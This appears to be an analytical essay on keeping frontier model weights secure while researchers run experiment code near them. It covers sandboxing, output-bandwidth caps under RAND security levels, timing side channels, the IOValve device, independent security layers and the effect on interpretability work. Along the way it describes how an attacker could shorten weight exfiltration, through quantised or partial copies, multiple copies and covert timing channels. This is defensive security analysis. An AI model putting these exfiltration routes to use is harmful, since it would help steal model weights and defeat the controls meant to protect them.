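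A checker for Nvidia's chips would be harder to write because Nvidia doesn't fully document their machine code. The checker could examine the code one step earlier, in Nvidia's documented intermediate language, but the company using it would then have to trust Nvidia's assembler. It would also still have to trust libraries such as cuBLAS, unless it replaced them with kernels that the checker can analyse.

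*Verified Execution*, a set of principles for Google's Fuchsia operating system, recommends against parsing complex untrusted data to check code before it runs. It also rarely allows programs to generate new machine code as they run. Checking a signature on compiled code follows both principles. A machine-code checker proves much more than a signature check, but it has to parse code that an attacker may have written, so it needs its own sandbox and careful review.

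Researchers would have to wait for compilation and checking before each new experiment, although small changes to the input values would not require either. The compiling machine may also need the same model of GPU as the executor, because XLA can time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest.

### A separate sandbox for each graph

The company can also start a new process or virtual machine for each graph and destroy it afterwards. A sandbox around the process can block access to files, the network and most system calls. This protects other researchers' results, encryption keys and the rest of the machine.

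Confinement doesn't protect the weights. They have to be inside the confined environment because the MatMul kernel reads them, so an attacker who controls the kernel can read them too. Making the weights read-only would stop the attacker from changing them but not from copying them.

The sandbox also has to give the executor access to the accelerator. A process can't normally start a GPU kernel without sending requests to the driver, so if the sandbox is an ordinary process, a driver flaw can give the attacker the whole machine. A virtual machine with its own GPU is better because it can run its own copy of the driver. An attacker who exploits that driver controls the virtual machine's operating system, but still has to break through the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) or the GPU's firmware to get further.

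Splitting the executor gives better protection than putting all of it in one sandbox:

```
process A    parses, checks and optimises the graph    no weights, no GPU
process B    runs the permitted kernels                weights and GPU
process C    counts and releases the outputs           no weights, no GPU
```

Five of the 17 relevant fixes in ONNX Runtime in 2026 were for flaws outside the kernels, so an attacker who exploited those flaws would have gained control of only process A. The other 12 were for flaws in kernels, which have to run in process B. Process C should run on a different machine if possible, so that a driver exploit can't reach the output counter.

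Chrome separates its graphics code in a similar way. According to *Milkomeda*, an article on reusing Chrome's GPU checks elsewhere, the browser sends each GPU call to a separate process, which checks it against a copy of the GPU's state before passing it on. Chrome's developers added this layer because graphics libraries and drivers had so many flaws. Process B could likewise check every kernel launch that process A requests.

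The SL5 draft goes further and calls for accelerators that protect the weights even from their own host computer. The weights would arrive encrypted, and only signed code on the accelerator could use them, so an attacker who took over the CPU side of process B would still not have the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that current chips don't fully offer this. For example, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depends on a protected environment on the CPU.

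Starting a fresh sandbox for every graph also means reloading the weights. At 100 gigabytes per second, a 1-terabyte model takes ten seconds to load, which is tolerable for an experiment that runs for an hour but not for one that takes a tenth of a second. The company could keep the weights loaded for one researcher's session and restart the sandbox only between researchers. It should also reset the GPU, since TensorFlow's security policy warns that bugs in accelerators might let an attacker leave malicious code running on them.

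Sandboxes on shared hardware can leak data even when they block every official output channel. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues) presented an early sandbox for untrusted code that works on secret data. Each module processes an input once and then keeps nothing about it. This closes many channels, but a program inside such a sandbox can still use the processor or memory heavily to send a 1 and lightly to send a 0, and a program outside can measure the difference. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) points out that Ryoan and its successors generally treat such hardware channels as out of scope.

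### How long a theft takes

Even if all the software fails, the attacker still has to move the weights out of the building. A cap on outgoing data makes that slow if a separate device enforces it. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware such as cables with limited bandwidth.

For a 1-terabyte model, RAND's example limits would work out like this:

| Level | Limit | Data allowed per year | Time to copy 1 TB |
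|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, for arbitrary research code | 1% of the weights per year | 10 GB | 100 years |
| SL4, for all connections | 5% of the weights per year | 50 GB | 20 years |
| SL5, for an isolated network | 50 GB per month | 600 GB | 20 months |

Oddly, the SL5 limit is much looser than the SL4 one for a model of this size, though the two would be equal for a 12-terabyte model. RAND's levels are cumulative, so the SL4 cap presumably still applies to network connections at SL5, while the 50-gigabyte limit also covers discs, paper and anything else that leaves. Several people have to approve each such removal.

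RAND's suggested quota for individual researchers, 1 gigabyte a month each, doesn't fit its own SL3 limit either. With 50 accounts, which RAND gives as an example of a maximum, researchers could together take out 600 gigabytes a year. That stays within 1 percent of the weights only if the weights total at least 60 terabytes. A company should set the total first and then divide it among researchers.

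Twenty years sounds safe, but the attacker doesn't need every bit. Models often work well with weights rounded to 4 bits, and RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will take only those. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND warns that stealing perhaps a quarter of the weights might already provide dangerous capabilities. If the original weights have 16 bits each, the times shrink as follows:

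| What the attacker takes | Size | At 50 GB per year | At 50 GB per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at 16 bits | 1,000 GB | 20 years | 20 months |
| All weights at 4 bits | 250 GB | 5 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 62.5 GB | 15 months | 5 to 6 weeks |

The SL5 draft expects an operation to last for years, so an attacker could easily wait fifteen months. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. This lowers the SL4 limit to 5 gigabytes a year, and at that rate stealing the 62.5 gigabytes in the last row would take 12.5 years.

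Extra channels shorten the time again. RAND allows a company to keep copies of the weights in several protected places, and its cap seems to apply to each place separately. If four places each had a cap of 50 gigabytes a year, an attacker with access to all of them could take the 62.5 gigabytes in less than four months. The company has to set one limit for all copies and count the data leaving through every channel, including error messages and maintenance logs.

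The SL5 draft also relies on hardware limits, which it describes as a hard cap that holds even if nobody detects the theft. It gives no number for the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question. It also acknowledges that the limits work only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. If developers learn to build dangerous models of a few gigabytes, no practical cap will protect those models.

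### Sending data at a constant rate

Limiting the number of bytes doesn't stop leaks through timing. IOValve, which Lee and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, addresses this by using a separate small computer to control all traffic.

That computer is a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable network card with its own processor and memory. It is the main computer's only connection to the outside. The main computer can run any software, including unmodified PyTorch, and IOValve trusts none of it. The DPU collects outgoing data, encrypts it, and sends it in fixed-size packets at fixed intervals. When there is no real data to send, it sends dummy data.

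To test it, Lee and colleagues ran a program that flooded the main computer's memory with requests. With ordinary networking, the average message delay rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, a difference that could easily carry a signal. When the messages came from the DPU's own memory, the delay rose from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds. Fine-tuning Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters took 2.1 to 4.1 percent longer with IOValve. The test system had only two computers, with one older GPU each.

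The main parts of IOValve have 2,211 lines of C, which a few people could review thoroughly. The trusted code base is much larger, because that count excludes libraries and the DPU runs Linux. Still, the DPU accepts only fixed-size messages from fixed memory locations, so a hostile program has few ways to make it misbehave, and it would be a much harder target than a graph compiler.

IOValve protects a data owner, who receives all the results, from spies on the network. With an executor, the researcher who receives the results may be the thief, so encryption doesn't help and the output rate has to be very low. A device that sent one packet of about 1,585 bytes every second, whether or not anyone had results to collect, would enforce a limit of 50 gigabytes a year and also hide the timing of runs.

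The IOValve paper describes the design as less suitable for chatbots and other uses that need quick answers of unpredictable length. IOValve also needs whole physical machines and assumes that attackers can't tamper with the hardware. The SL5 draft doesn't allow that assumption, so a company would have to add physical protection.

### Independent layers

RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it should remain secure when every other layer has failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the company must treat the whole system as having failed.

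Most of the measures in this section would not pass that test. A validator can't protect the weights if an attacker exploits a kernel it permits, and process isolation can't protect them once an attacker is in process B. A hardware limit on outgoing data is the clearest example of an independent layer, because it doesn't depend on any of the executor's code.

An invented calculation shows why independence matters. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of breaking each layer, then the chance of breaking them all is:

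```
four independent layers:                      0.2⁴ = 0.16%
eight independent layers:                     0.2⁸ = 0.000256%
four layers, three of which share a driver:   at least 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%
```

In the last case, one flaw in the driver breaks three layers, so the company really has only two. It could add a real layer by putting two output limiters in series, with hardware and software from different suppliers. The SL5 draft already requires this kind of diversity for the encryption devices between buildings.

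### Verified fused kernels

A fused kernel performs several operations in one step. According to Thiergart and colleagues, a company could allow only fused kernels that have been verified not to leak, without waiting for chip makers to add new features, though these kernels may be more complicated to build.

For the small graph, one kernel that takes X and returns P would keep Z and S on the chip, but an attacker can still recover an equivalent of W from P alone with four rows of input. A safer kernel would return only the index of the most likely answer, which reveals at most two bits per row when there are four possible answers.

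Leaks from combinations of approved kernels are harder to rule out. Suppose a second approved kernel lets researchers add a vector they choose to S, a common way to test what a model's internal values do. An attacker could adjust the vector until the most likely answer changes, and so learn the differences between entries of S a few bits at a time. Twenty approved kernels form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting the orders in which someone could call them.

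A realistic goal is to prove that each kernel has no memory errors and reveals at most a certain number of bits per call. Nobody could verify that a useful kernel leaks nothing, because every useful answer reveals something about the weights. Given such proofs for each kernel, the output limit would cover combinations of calls, since the attacker couldn't collect more than the total it allows.

### Could researchers still work?

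Interpretability researchers look at unexpected internal values, change their code and look again, often without knowing in advance which numbers will matter. Under all these restrictions, they would have to wait for a compiler and a checker, work without their usual tools, and make do with very little data.

The output limit would be the most disruptive. Fifty gigabytes a year is 137 megabytes a day for the whole company. In a model with 100 layers and 16,384 values per token in each layer, recording every layer's output for one 1,000-token text produces about 3.3 gigabytes, which would use up 24 days of the allowance.

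RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that reduce productivity the most.

One reply is that researchers rarely need to export the raw values, because they can submit a graph that computes a summary next to the weights and returns a few numbers. The same daily allowance would cover 34 million four-byte results. Training a second network to interpret the model's internal values may produce several gigabytes of new weights, but these can also stay inside, where the executor can store them as another secret tensor and use them in later graphs. The SL5 draft takes the same approach. It recommends, for example, aggregating results inside the enclave and removing a model's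 intermediate reasoning from its responses.

Researchers can also develop their methods on a smaller, less sensitive model with ordinary tools, and send a graph to the executor only when the experiment works. For this reason, the draft allows rapid prototyping outside the weight enclaves. Prototyping this way helps less when the behaviour under study appears only in the largest model.

For work that fits neither approach, RAND describes an isolated room where up to 50 people could run any code on the weights without output limits. They could take out only what they remember or what guards allow through. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible research but expensive and hard to scale.

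These replies are convincing for experiments with a clear question and a short answer, but weaker for debugging and open-ended exploration, where a researcher may need to see thousands of values to notice that one is strange. No company appears to have published a trial in which an interpretability team worked under such limits, so how much they would hinder research is still a matter of opinion. A company could measure this cheaply by imposing the limits on a team that studies a model with public weights, where a mistake in the executor would do no harm.
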